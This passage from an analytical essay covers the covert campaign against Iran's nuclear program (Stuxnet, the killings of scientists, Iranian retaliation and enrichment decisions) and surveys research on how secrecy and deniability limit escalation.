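### The price of the disguise

Stuxnet's makers had to learn a great deal about Natanz. Albright and colleagues point out that even the IAEA's inspectors did not know what equipment regulated the speed of the centrifuges there, so if Stuxnet was made for Natanz, its makers knew more about the plant than the inspectors did. They also needed someone to carry the first version into the plant, and for the later version they used four software flaws unknown to the companies that made the software.

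In an excerpt published in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into disguising the attack. He thinks most of that went into the pressure attack, for which the attackers had to build a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges and run it with real uranium gas. He expects later attackers may spend less, because some will not mind if the victim knows.

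Estimates of Stuxnet's total cost are rough. Vićić and colleagues write that the United States and Israel spent billions of dollars trying to keep it secret, but they give no breakdown, and the figure seems high for one piece of malware. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, concluded in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (*International Security*, 2017) that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also estimated that each side valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what it spent, so the expense probably mattered little to either.

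Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that this complexity undercuts the popular belief that cyberattacks favor the weak. An operation like Stuxnet needed spies, engineers, test equipment and years of patience, which powerful states have and most others lack. In his view, it gave strong states a small additional advantage over a weaker one. The case is a limited guide to contests between equals, because the United States and Israel were attacking a country whose technology was decades old and whose suppliers were often smugglers.

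### Escape and discovery

The control computers at Natanz had no connection to the internet. The 2009 version of Stuxnet could get in without a mole because it copied itself between Windows computers and onto removable drives, until someone who worked at the plant plugged one in. The same copying could also carry it out of the plant. Vićić and colleagues blame its escape on a coding error, while Albright and colleagues blame the design, since Stuxnet had to spread widely to have a good chance of reaching its target. It eventually infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran and the rest in countries including India, Finland and the United States.

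Stuxnet did little harm to most of those computers, because it attacked machinery only where it found the right equipment. But some of them began to crash, which led to its discovery. VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the malware in June 2010, and its employee Sergey Ulasen announced the finding on an internet forum on July 12. The attackers had programmed Stuxnet to stop spreading in June 2012, two years after VirusBlokAda found it.

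Researchers found Stuxnet before they understood its purpose. In September 2010 the *Christian Science Monitor* was still asking in a headline whether it was meant to destroy Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. By November, Symantec and Albright's institute had linked it to centrifuge speed. The attackers had also left the old pressure attack in the new version, switched off but intact, and Langner calls this by far the best evidence of their target. Someone had uploaded a copy of the first version to VirusTotal in 2007, where it attracted no more notice than fast16 later did. Langner thinks researchers might never have recognized the first version without the careless second one.

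On November 23, 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus more than a year earlier and that Iran had stopped it before it did any harm. But on November 29, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The attack was now public, and Iran had at least a general idea of who was responsible. From then on, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever a machine failed. That suspicion could waste their time, but it also let them explain failures without doubting their own ability. Vićić and colleagues think this makes later sabotage less effective.

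### How much time Iran lost

The best evidence of the damage comes from the IAEA, which counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

That was far more than usual. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, which for 8,692 machines would be up to about 870 a year, or 220 in three months. Vićić and colleagues put the raised rate at perhaps more than 20%, a figure from Zetter's book on Stuxnet. The number of cascades enriching uranium in the section had already fallen before the replacements, from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November.

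Stuxnet probably caused the centrifuge failures at Natanz, but this has not been proven. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment Stuxnet targeted. They also considered whether Iran had built a bad batch of centrifuges, but thought this less likely because the neighboring section ran fairly well and a manufacturing fault should have appeared sooner. Langner points out that nobody knows how many control computers were infected.

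Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was replacing the broken machines, and then stayed at the higher level. In the following months the plant used more uranium gas for each kilogram it enriched, but Albright and colleagues did not know whether Stuxnet was the reason. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

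Sanger reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the plant's output, which was higher than before.

Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, rejected such claims in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She went through the IAEA's figures and found the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She acknowledged that enrichment might have grown even faster without Stuxnet, but saw no setback. She also argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. In remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she said that it had made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities, while other countries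 believed the program was crippled and left it to progress quietly.

Lindsay is less severe and thinks Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He and Barzashka differ mainly over the baseline. She compares Iran's output with its earlier output and finds no loss. But measuring a delay requires comparing output with what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet, since a plant's output can grow every year and still be behind schedule. Nobody outside Iran knows the schedule, and the American officials who put the delay at 18 months to two years had an interest in the operation's success.

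The figures fit a delay of months better than one of years. A thousand centrifuges were more than a tenth of those installed, but the IR-1 was cheap to replace, and many of the machines at Natanz were not yet enriching uranium. Barzashka's further claim that Iran benefited overall is harder to support with these figures, because they measure how much uranium Iran enriched, not its computer security or its enemies' complacency.

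Each time, the attackers stopped short of wrecking a cascade. This protected the disguise, but it also left Iran with losses that its factories could replace. In November 2010, the month Ahmadinejad admitted the attack, the IAEA reported that Iran had brought about 1,000 more centrifuges into operation.

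## The killing of Iranian scientists and Iran's responses, 2010 to 2021

While Stuxnet was wearing out centrifuges at Natanz, someone began killing Iranian scientists on the streets of Tehran. Early rotor failures could look like bad engineering, but the bombings were plainly attacks, so Iran knew from the first death that it was being targeted. It soon decided who was responsible and retaliated abroad within two years. After another killing in 2020 and an explosion at Natanz in 2021, it also responded by enriching uranium to higher levels.

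### Five killings, 2010 to 2020

A bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physics professor at the University of Tehran, as he left home for work on January 12, 2010. On November 29, motorcyclists stuck bombs to two cars in Tehran at almost the same time. One bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist driving the other car, heard something hit it, saw a motorcycle behind him and told his wife to get out. Both were injured but survived.

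In July 2011 gunmen on a motorcycle shot Darioush Rezaeinejad outside his home, after he and his wife had picked up their daughter from kindergarten. On January 11, 2012, a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked on the commercial side of the Natanz plant.

None of these four men was obviously irreplaceable. Ali-Mohammadi specialized in particle physics, which has little to do with building a bomb. Rezaeinejad was a doctoral student in electrical engineering, and Iran's intelligence minister said he had no connection with nuclear work. But the Associated Press, citing a foreign official and a former UN inspector, reported that he had studied high-voltage switches, which can set off the explosives in a warhead.

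The fifth victim, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was much more senior. He had led the weapons program that, according to American intelligence, Iran halted in 2003. On November 27, 2020, attackers killed him near Damavand, east of Tehran, with a remote-controlled machine gun that they had smuggled into the country.

Some lists of the scientists killed begin with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a professor who died in Shiraz in January 2007. Iran blamed a faulty gas heater, the American intelligence company Stratfor blamed the Mossad, and his sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Because these accounts conflict, his death is poor evidence for any argument about the campaign.

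### Who was responsible

Iran accused Israel and the United States of the killings. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, categorically denied any American role. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman that the United States had nothing to do with the killings and that they were illegal. Israel neither confirmed nor denied its role, but officials in the Obama administration reportedly confirmed that Israel was responsible for the attacks of 2010 to 2012.

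Iran's evidence is less reliable. In 2012 state television broadcast the confessions of 12 people accused of the killings. One of them, Maziar Ebrahimi, later told the BBC that Iranian interrogators had tortured him, and Iran eventually cleared him. But Western intelligence officials reportedly considered the confession of Majid Jamali Fashi genuine. He said the Mossad had trained him near Tel Aviv, and Iran executed him in May 2012.

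The closest thing to an Israeli admission came in June 2021 from Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of the Mossad. Israel Hayom's *Ex-Mossad chief hints Israel behind attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities* (2021) describes his remarks as a clear warning to Iranian scientists that they too could become targets. By hinting, a former official can threaten people without his government admitting anything.

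Israel was very probably responsible for the killings, though most of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials. Iran never had much doubt about this, so the attacks were attributed even though Israel did not acknowledge them.

### Whether killing scientists slows a program

The killers wanted to deprive Iran's nuclear program of the victims' knowledge and to frighten others. The Diplomat's *Are Iran Assassinations Working?* (2012) describes the aims as deterring potential recruits and terrorizing people already in the program.

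The killings cannot have deprived Iran of much knowledge unless the victims were unusually hard to replace. Thousands of other scientists may work on Iran's program. Even if it employed only 2,000 specialists, the five deaths removed 0.25% of them. If the victims were replaceable, most of any effect would have to come from changes in how the remaining scientists behaved.

The journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman wrote that after the killings some scientists left the nuclear program but stayed in Iran, and that experts from China, Russia and Pakistan became reluctant to work there even for high pay. Hayden called the killings illegal but told Bergman they had been the most effective way of stopping the program. By that account, the killings delayed the program by years, partly because Iran had to assign bodyguards, search for moles and screen its equipment. Stuxnet had placed similar burdens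 on Iran.

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew between 2008 and 2013, a period that includes all four of the earlier killings, so enrichment figures do not show a delay of years. These figures are an incomplete test, however, because the killings could also have delayed weapons research that inspectors could not measure. Shahriari was an expert on the movement of neutrons, and Rezaeinejad may have worked on switches for a warhead.

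In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark describe nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national programs. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq. Jordan and Whitlark count ten deaths in Iran between 2007 and June 2025, so their list presumably includes cases less certain than the five above.

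They conclude that removing experts may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and that it could make a government want nuclear weapons more. A dead scientist can become a martyr, which strengthens support for the government and leads it to redouble its efforts. Iran treated its dead scientists as martyrs, and by 2014 the wrecked cars of four scientists were on display in the grounds of a Tehran museum.

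This conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The cases range from Allied troops seizing German physicists in 1945 to motorcycle bombings, and capturing a scientist is very different from killing one. Governments also tend to attack the programs that worry them most, and those programs might advance further than others even if every attack slowed them down. Jordan and Whitlark do not compare them with similar programs whose scientists were never attacked, which would be necessary to measure the effect.

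The CIA reportedly used a milder method to deprive Iran of expertise, recruiting Iranian scientists under a program called "Brain Drain". Four are said to have defected between 2005 and 2008. Defection removes a scientist's knowledge from a program, as killing does, and the defector can also reveal what the program is doing. According to the Israeli writers Yaakov Katz and Yoaz Hendel, defectors provided information about a second enrichment plant that Iran was secretly building in a mountain near Qom. Iran later used this plant, Fordow, for its response to Fakhrizadeh's death.

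Abbasi's career after the bombing illustrates one way the campaign could backfire. Iran made him head of its atomic energy organization in 2011. In September 2012 he said that "terrorists and saboteurs" had infiltrated the IAEA, whose inspectors were the outside world's best source of information about Iran's program. Having escaped a car bomb, he had an obvious reason to distrust foreigners who asked where his colleagues worked, but that distrust also suited a government with things to hide from inspectors.

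### Retaliation abroad

In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, attackers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia with bombs. The attacker in New Delhi used a motorcycle and a magnetic bomb, the method of the Tehran killings. In Bangkok an Iranian lost his legs when a grenade he had thrown at police bounced back. *Time* later reported that Iran had hastily organized up to 20 attacks on Israeli missions that year, none of which had succeeded. In July a bomber killed five Israeli tourists and their driver on a bus in Bulgaria. The Bulgarian government blamed Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports.

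The attacks on diplomats were probably revenge for the scientists, since they copied the method used to kill them. The Bulgarian bombing is harder to interpret, because Hezbollah had its own motive for revenge on Israel, the killing of its military commander, Imad Mughniyeh, in 2008. Iran also had quarrels unrelated to the scientists. In 2011 American prosecutors charged two men over an Iranian plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in a Washington restaurant.

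Iran or its supporters also attacked computers. On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility, and American officials blamed Iran. Aramco kept pumping oil, but its staff had to work without much of the office network.

Between late 2011 and 2013, attackers also flooded the websites of 46 American financial companies with traffic, at times locking hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians whom they linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

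The best evidence of motive is a secret NSA paper from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later. According to the paper, intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. The paper also noted that Iran had learned from an attack in April 2012, four months before Shamoon, when malware wiped computers in its own oil industry. The NSA had no self-serving reason to reach this conclusion, which implied that attacks on Iran were teaching Iran how to attack others.

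Still, not every incident should be counted as a response to sabotage. In March 2012 the European Union cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, and a government angry about that would also have chosen banks as targets.

Neither the killings nor Iran's responses led to open war. Iran generally denied responsibility for its attacks, just as Israel had avoided claiming the killings, and the attacks did limited damage. But much of the harm fell on people and companies with no part in the campaign against Iran, including tourists, bank customers and a Saudi oil company. A government that counts only the direct effects of sabotage will overlook this harm.

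### The claim that sabotage helped bring about the 2015 agreement

The best argument for the covert campaign is that a diplomatic success followed it. In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and enrich to no more than 3.67%. It also agreed not to enrich at Fordow until 2031. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear sanctions.

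In the January 2016 New York Times article *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, David Sanger argued that sabotage deserved some credit alongside the diplomacy and sanctions that President Obama publicly credited. He reported that many of Obama's aides believed a covert American program had played a critical part in persuading Iran to bargain. The program had begun under President Bill Clinton and grown over the next 15 years. In one operation, American agents tampered with power supplies bound for Natanz, and in 2006 they blew up, destroying about 50 centrifuges.

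Sabotage might have helped first by delaying the program. Sanger thought Stuxnet had probably slowed it by only a year or so, but a year could have mattered a great deal. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister at the time, later said that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had nearly ordered an attack on Iran three times, coming closest in 2012. The harshest sanctions were only then taking effect. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014. If the program had been a year further along, Israel might have attacked before Iran felt the full effect of the sanctions.

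Sabotage may also have given the United States more bargaining power. According to Sanger, it convinced Iran's elite that foreign agents were deep inside the program. A government that expects to be caught building a bomb in secret gives up much less by admitting inspectors than one that thinks it could go undetected.

In *The Covert War against Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the political scientist Richard Maher (2012) called covert action "increasingly ineffective, self-defeating, and counterproductive" and predicted that it would make a compromise harder to reach. Iran agreed to a compromise three years later. In later work Maher shifted his emphasis, asking whether the campaign had delayed Iran, strengthened American diplomacy and helped compel Iran to accept limits. He allowed that it could count as a success compared with leaving Iran alone, in which case Iran might have had more centrifuges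 and a larger stockpile. This is the right comparison, but nobody can check it, for the same reason that nobody can settle how long Stuxnet delayed Iran.

Changes in diplomacy and Iranian politics explain the timing of the deal with Iran better than sabotage does, since Stuxnet did its known damage in 2009 and 2010. American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013 on a platform that included relief from sanctions, and that August the United States offered to consider letting Iran keep a small enrichment program. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, disputed even the effect of sanctions, pointing out that the number of centrifuges had grown as sanctions tightened. Sanger himself wrote that it might be years before anyone knew how much covert action had contributed.

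The argument is also weaker for killings than for sabotaged equipment such as faulty power supplies. Clinton publicly denounced the killings. Raviv and Melman report that American officials criticized the unknown killers for hurting the prospects for talks, which shrank after every attack. The campaign reportedly stopped in 2013 after the Obama administration pressed Israel to end it during the negotiations, though Mossad officials had also decided that it put their best agents in Iran at too much risk. American negotiators evidently believed that more killings would make an agreement less likely, so if covert pressure did help the talks, it may have done so partly because the killings had stopped.

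### From 3.67% to 20%

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran waited about a year, then began to breach the limits step by step. According to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace, it exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile in July 2019 and the limits on advanced centrifuges that September. By November 2020 it had more than 12 times the permitted amount of low-enriched uranium. Iran calibrated these steps to pressure European governments into helping offset the American sanctions.

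Fakhrizadeh died that month, and four days later Iran's parliament passed a bill requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and to stockpile 120 kilograms of it a year. The bill also ordered restrictions on inspectors unless the United States lifted its oil and banking sanctions within a month. Rouhani said he opposed the bill because it could harm diplomacy. The Guardian Council, a body of 12 jurists and scholars that can veto laws, extended the deadline to two months and approved the bill.

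Iran began enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow on January 4, 2021. Davenport (2021), writing for the Arms Control Association, notes that Iran had told the IAEA in advance, as it had before its earlier breaches. A state rushing secretly toward a bomb would not have given notice.

Uranium enriched to 20% has already undergone most of the work needed to reach 90%, so the step from 3.67% to 20% is more important than it looks. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes the uranium-238. At 3.67%, about 26 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and at 20% only 4 remain. At 90%, there is about one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235.

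Fakhrizadeh's killing prompted the law but was only part of its cause. The bill made detailed demands about American sanctions, which were unrelated to the killing. Its supporters were conservatives who had disliked the 2015 agreement from the start, and they could hardly have worked out a whole nuclear policy in the four days after his death. Breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, had already fallen from a year to about three months by November 2020, according to an estimate cited by The Iran Primer. That drop resulted from the American withdrawal from the agreement and Iran's response to it.

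The killing did change who controlled the policy. Rouhani's government had endorsed the earlier breaches and could adjust them as talks required. Parliament forced the move to 20% enrichment against his wishes, less than two months before Joe Biden took office promising to rejoin the agreement if Iran complied with it. Rouhani's opponents would have tried to constrain him anyway, but the killing of a national hero made it harder for him to resist.

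Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, suggests that Fakhrizadeh was killed less to prevent a bomb than to embarrass Rouhani's government and keep it from reaching an understanding with Biden. He points out that Fakhrizadeh's program was already suspended, and that losing one official was unlikely to slow a new program much. Perkovich infers the motive from the killing's timing and likely effects. If he is right, Iran's reaction was part of what the attackers wanted, and it would be a mistake to judge the killing only by how much it delayed the program.

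The law also reduced what outsiders could see. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information than the basic safeguards do. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), IAEA head Rafael Grossi negotiated a three-month arrangement that preserved some monitoring. The basic inspections continued, but countries worried about a secret Iranian bomb now had less information than before the killing.

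### The explosion at Natanz and the move to 60%

On April 11, 2021, sabotage damaged centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz. Intelligence officials told reporters that an explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power system and would hold up production for at least nine months. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim the attack. At the time, diplomats in Vienna were trying to bring the United States back into the nuclear agreement and Iran back within its limits.

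Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. A senior diplomat said it would also replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 more with 50% greater capacity, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization. Enrichment to 60% began by April 16 at the same site, in a smaller above-ground plant that the attackers had not hit. Gambrell (2021), in *Iran Starts Enriching Uranium to 60%, Its Highest Level Ever*, reported that Iranian officials and state media presented the enrichment as a response to the sabotage.

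On February 22, seven weeks before the explosion, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had already said that Iran "may even increase enrichment to 60%", according to Iran Watch's *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed* (2021). He mentioned nuclear propulsion as a possible use. The Iran Primer reported the remark as a warning of what Iran might do if American sanctions remained in place, but Khamenei set no date. The sanctions and the Vienna talks explain why Iran was considering 60%, while the sabotage best explains why it acted in April.

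Iran told the IAEA that the 60 per cent-enriched uranium would improve its medical isotopes. Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran had no credible civilian need for uranium at that level. In *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, an analyst at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute agreed that Iran had no realistic use for it, and read the decision as a political message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium.

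The amounts support this reading. Iran first produced 9 grams an hour, then planned to cut this to 5 grams so that the leftover uranium would be suitable for making 20% fuel. At 5 grams an hour, it would have needed almost a year to make 42 kilograms, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb if enriched further. A government in a hurry to get a weapon would have used more centrifuges. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) likewise describes Iran as initially treating its nuclear program as leverage.

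Iran could physically reverse its enrichment to 20% and 60% by diluting the uranium or shipping it abroad. Zarif had called the move to 20% "fully reversible" if all parties returned to compliance, and SIPRI found that the move to 60% created no significant new technical barrier to restoring the agreement. But Iran's engineers would keep what they had learned from running the centrifuges at 60%, so Iran's restraint does not show that the sabotage did little harm.

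Reversing the step also required a deal, and the Vienna talks did not produce one. The sabotage was not the only reason. The United States and Iran disagreed about sanctions and about who should act first, and in June 2021 Iranians elected a more conservative president, Ebrahim Raisi. But the step Iran announced two days after the explosion outlasted the damage to the power system. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further.

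## How secrecy can limit escalation: the research from 2015 to 2026

Israel and Iran attacked each other for more than a decade without going to open war, and for most of that time neither admitted much of what it was doing. Political scientists have used older wars, cyberattacks and surveys to study whether such silence helps keep a conflict small. Much of their work responds to Austin Carson of the University of Chicago, who tried to explain why enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets.

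### Why a rival might stay quiet

Carson presented his theory in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean War, and extended it in the book *Secret Wars* (2018). He starts with two powerful states that back opposite sides in a local war but want to avoid a large war with each other. Hawks at home may demand revenge for any attack they can see. Each government may also mistake a limited step by the other for the start of something bigger.

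A state that joins the fighting secretly reduces both dangers. The rival's public sees no provocation, so it does not call for a response. The rival's intelligence services probably do notice, but the intruder's effort to hide suggests that it wants to keep the war limited. The rival's leaders could embarrass the intruder by exposing the operation, but their own hawks would immediately ask how they planned to respond. Leaders who also want a limited war may therefore keep the secret. Carson calls this collusion, although the two governments need never discuss it.

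Earlier research mostly assumed that democratic leaders hide operations from doves, who would object to the use of force. Carson argues that leaders hide them from hawks, who would push for more force. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes him as saying that leaders hope to "insulate themselves from hawkish reactions that would make limiting war more difficult". He accepts that secrecy can serve either purpose.

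### Soviet pilots over Korea

Carson's best-known case began in late 1950, when Soviet airmen started fighting American ones over Korea. Stalin took elaborate steps to disguise them. In an interview with American RadioWorks, the historian Kathryn Weathersby said that the pilots wore Chinese uniforms and flew planes with Chinese markings. They were not allowed to fly over territory held by UN forces, where the wreckage of a Soviet plane would have given them away. According to Preble, they also had orders to use only memorized Chinese words in dogfights, which one veteran recalled doing until the first real fight, when the pilots forgot the words.

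The Americans soon heard Russian on the radio, and they knew that China had no trained fighter pilots. *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), in which three political scientists review the book and Carson replies, gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel over the course of the war, including anti-aircraft crews. They took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953, and Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. The American government knew about the Soviet role and, as Lawfare notes, kept it secret until it declassified a wave of intelligence documents half a century later.

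American officials had expected the Soviet Union to be careful. John Davies of the State Department wrote that the Kremlin must realize it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy". If President Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have faced demands to attack their bases, and both countries had atomic bombs. Truman was under pressure to escalate even without such an announcement. In April 1951 he dismissed his commander in Korea, Douglas MacArthur, who was publicly pressing to widen the war against China, and the dismissal made Truman much less popular.

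Korea is strong evidence that two enemies can keep the same secret for years, but weaker evidence that the secret prevented a larger war. China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into Korea, and nobody believed they were "volunteers", yet Truman did not bomb China. He evidently had reasons to limit the war that did not depend on what the public knew. American intelligence officers may also have kept quiet partly to avoid revealing what they could overhear.

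### What the argument needs

Carson examined foreign interventions in several wars, including the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. His theory of why leaders choose secrecy correctly accounts for 12 of 16 interventions. This is a good result, but it does not measure whether secrecy prevented escalation, because a leader can hide an operation for fear of escalation even when the other side would not have escalated.

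The theory also holds only if both governments would rather lose the local contest than fight a large war. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers in Goddard, thinks this condition explains much of the restraint. In his view, great powers fight secretly over things they can accept losing, so he would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. A government that considers its nuclear program essential to its survival might not be restrained either.

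Secrecy can limit escalation only if other people who discover the operation also keep quiet. Carson finds that a government is more likely to protect a rival's secret when nobody else is exposing it. Few outsiders could have identified a Soviet pilot over North Korea, but a small private company exposed Stuxnet. Because private researchers now examine malware from around the world, a victim that wants to ignore a cyberattack may be unable to.

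Leaders must also be able to withstand looking passive. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer, notes that a democratic leader who responds only in secret may seem weak, and may be in worse trouble if the secret leaks. Carson replies that leaders can combine a modest public response with a riskier hidden one, or brief hawkish legislators privately.

The theory was developed for wars already under way, in which both powers are helping someone else, but sabotaging a civilian program means attacking the rival's own territory in peacetime. Syria's silence after the raid on al-Kibar suggests that the theory can extend to such attacks, though Syria had its own reasons to hide the reactor.

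### Denials that nobody believes

Secrecy is often much weaker than it was in Korea. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones for which the government could "plausibly disclaim" responsibility if they were discovered. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that many famous covert operations never met this standard. Few people believed American denials about the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 or the arming of Afghan rebels in the 1980s. Archives in the former Soviet bloc show that communist intelligence services knew about many supposedly secret Western operations.

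Cormac and Aldrich distinguish whether people can see who sponsored an operation from whether the sponsor admits it. A government may prefer an open secret to a real one, because an open secret lets it look tough without having to answer for what it did. President Kennedy was astonished when his approval rating rose to 82% after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion.

In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) used three survey experiments on Americans to test whether such a denial would calm the victim. Everyone read a fictional news report in which a foreign navy sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Half were told that the foreign government admitted the attack, and half that it denied it. Respondents then rated four responses, from public condemnation to invasion, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

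| Respondents | Accused country | Evidence against it | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 954 | Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | About 14 points lower |
| 477 | Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | About 21 points lower |
| 492 | Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and journalists | Less than 3.5 points lower, and not statistically significant at the usual level |

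In the 954-person experiment, a denial cut support for air strikes by 22% and support for war by 19%. Doubt about who was responsible explained about a third of the overall effect. Respondents also felt less insulted and worried less that doing nothing would hurt the United States' reputation. Most of the denial's effect disappeared when the evidence was overwhelming. Bloch and McManus note that an earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between a Russian denial and a Russian admission.

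These results suggest that a denial helps mainly when some people can still believe it. But the results come from members of the public, and officials usually know more. Bloch and McManus expect officials to care at least as much as the public about reputation and insult, which would make a false denial useful even with people who know it is false, but they did not test this on officials.

### Restraint after cyberattacks

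Researchers have many more cyberattacks to study than secret air wars. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), by Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan, argues that states rarely escalate with cyberattacks because such attacks are poorly suited to it. An attacker needs access to the right network, which it may not have when a crisis begins. It cannot be sure what the attack will do, and the damage is often limited. Using a software flaw also reveals it, and once the victim repairs it, the attacker cannot use it again. A victim that prefers to respond with conventional weapons has few options proportionate to the harm.

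These reasons would apply even if every attacker claimed responsibility, so cyberattacks may stay contained because they are weak and slow, and only partly because they are secret. A sponsor that found a way to do much more damage could not count on the same restraint.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that states have shown restraint but think it depends on calm conditions. When they wrote, no state had answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force, as far as anyone knew. In a period of relative peace, they argue, a cyberattack works like a pressure valve because it lets leaders act without killing anyone.

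They describe several ways this could change. States may attack increasingly important systems until one attack causes a crisis by itself. They saw an upward trend, with the United States' central cyber force growing from no one in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. If serious crises become frequent, governments may also stop treating cyberattacks as a harmless way to release tension.

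The worst case is a crisis in which war already seems likely. Cyber weapons work best as a surprise, so each side has a reason to use them early, before the other repairs its systems or strikes first. An intrusion that a government would have tolerated in a quiet year can then look like preparation for war. Healey and Jervis call this the escalation inversion, because weapons that calmed earlier disputes now make the crisis worse. Stuxnet's code came to light years after its makers began work, so a sabotage operation planned in peacetime may be discovered at a much more dangerous time.

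### How people choose to retaliate

Survey experiments can separate the means of an attack from its effects. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with attacks of similar magnitude and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider concluded that people see a firebreak, a sharp line between cyber conflict and conventional war.

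*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) tested whether attribution affects support for retaliation. The study varied the means and the damage too, but also how certain the government was about the attacker and how long it took to decide. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and the certainty and timing of attribution mattered most. Some of the reluctance that Kreps and Schneider found may therefore come from an assumption that cyberattacks are hard to trace. If so, a victim with good investigators would be less restrained.

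Sukin and Hedgecock then surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026). The cadets read that an attack in Somalia had killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either a cyberattack or an armed attack. Cadets picked one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to using physical force against a state.

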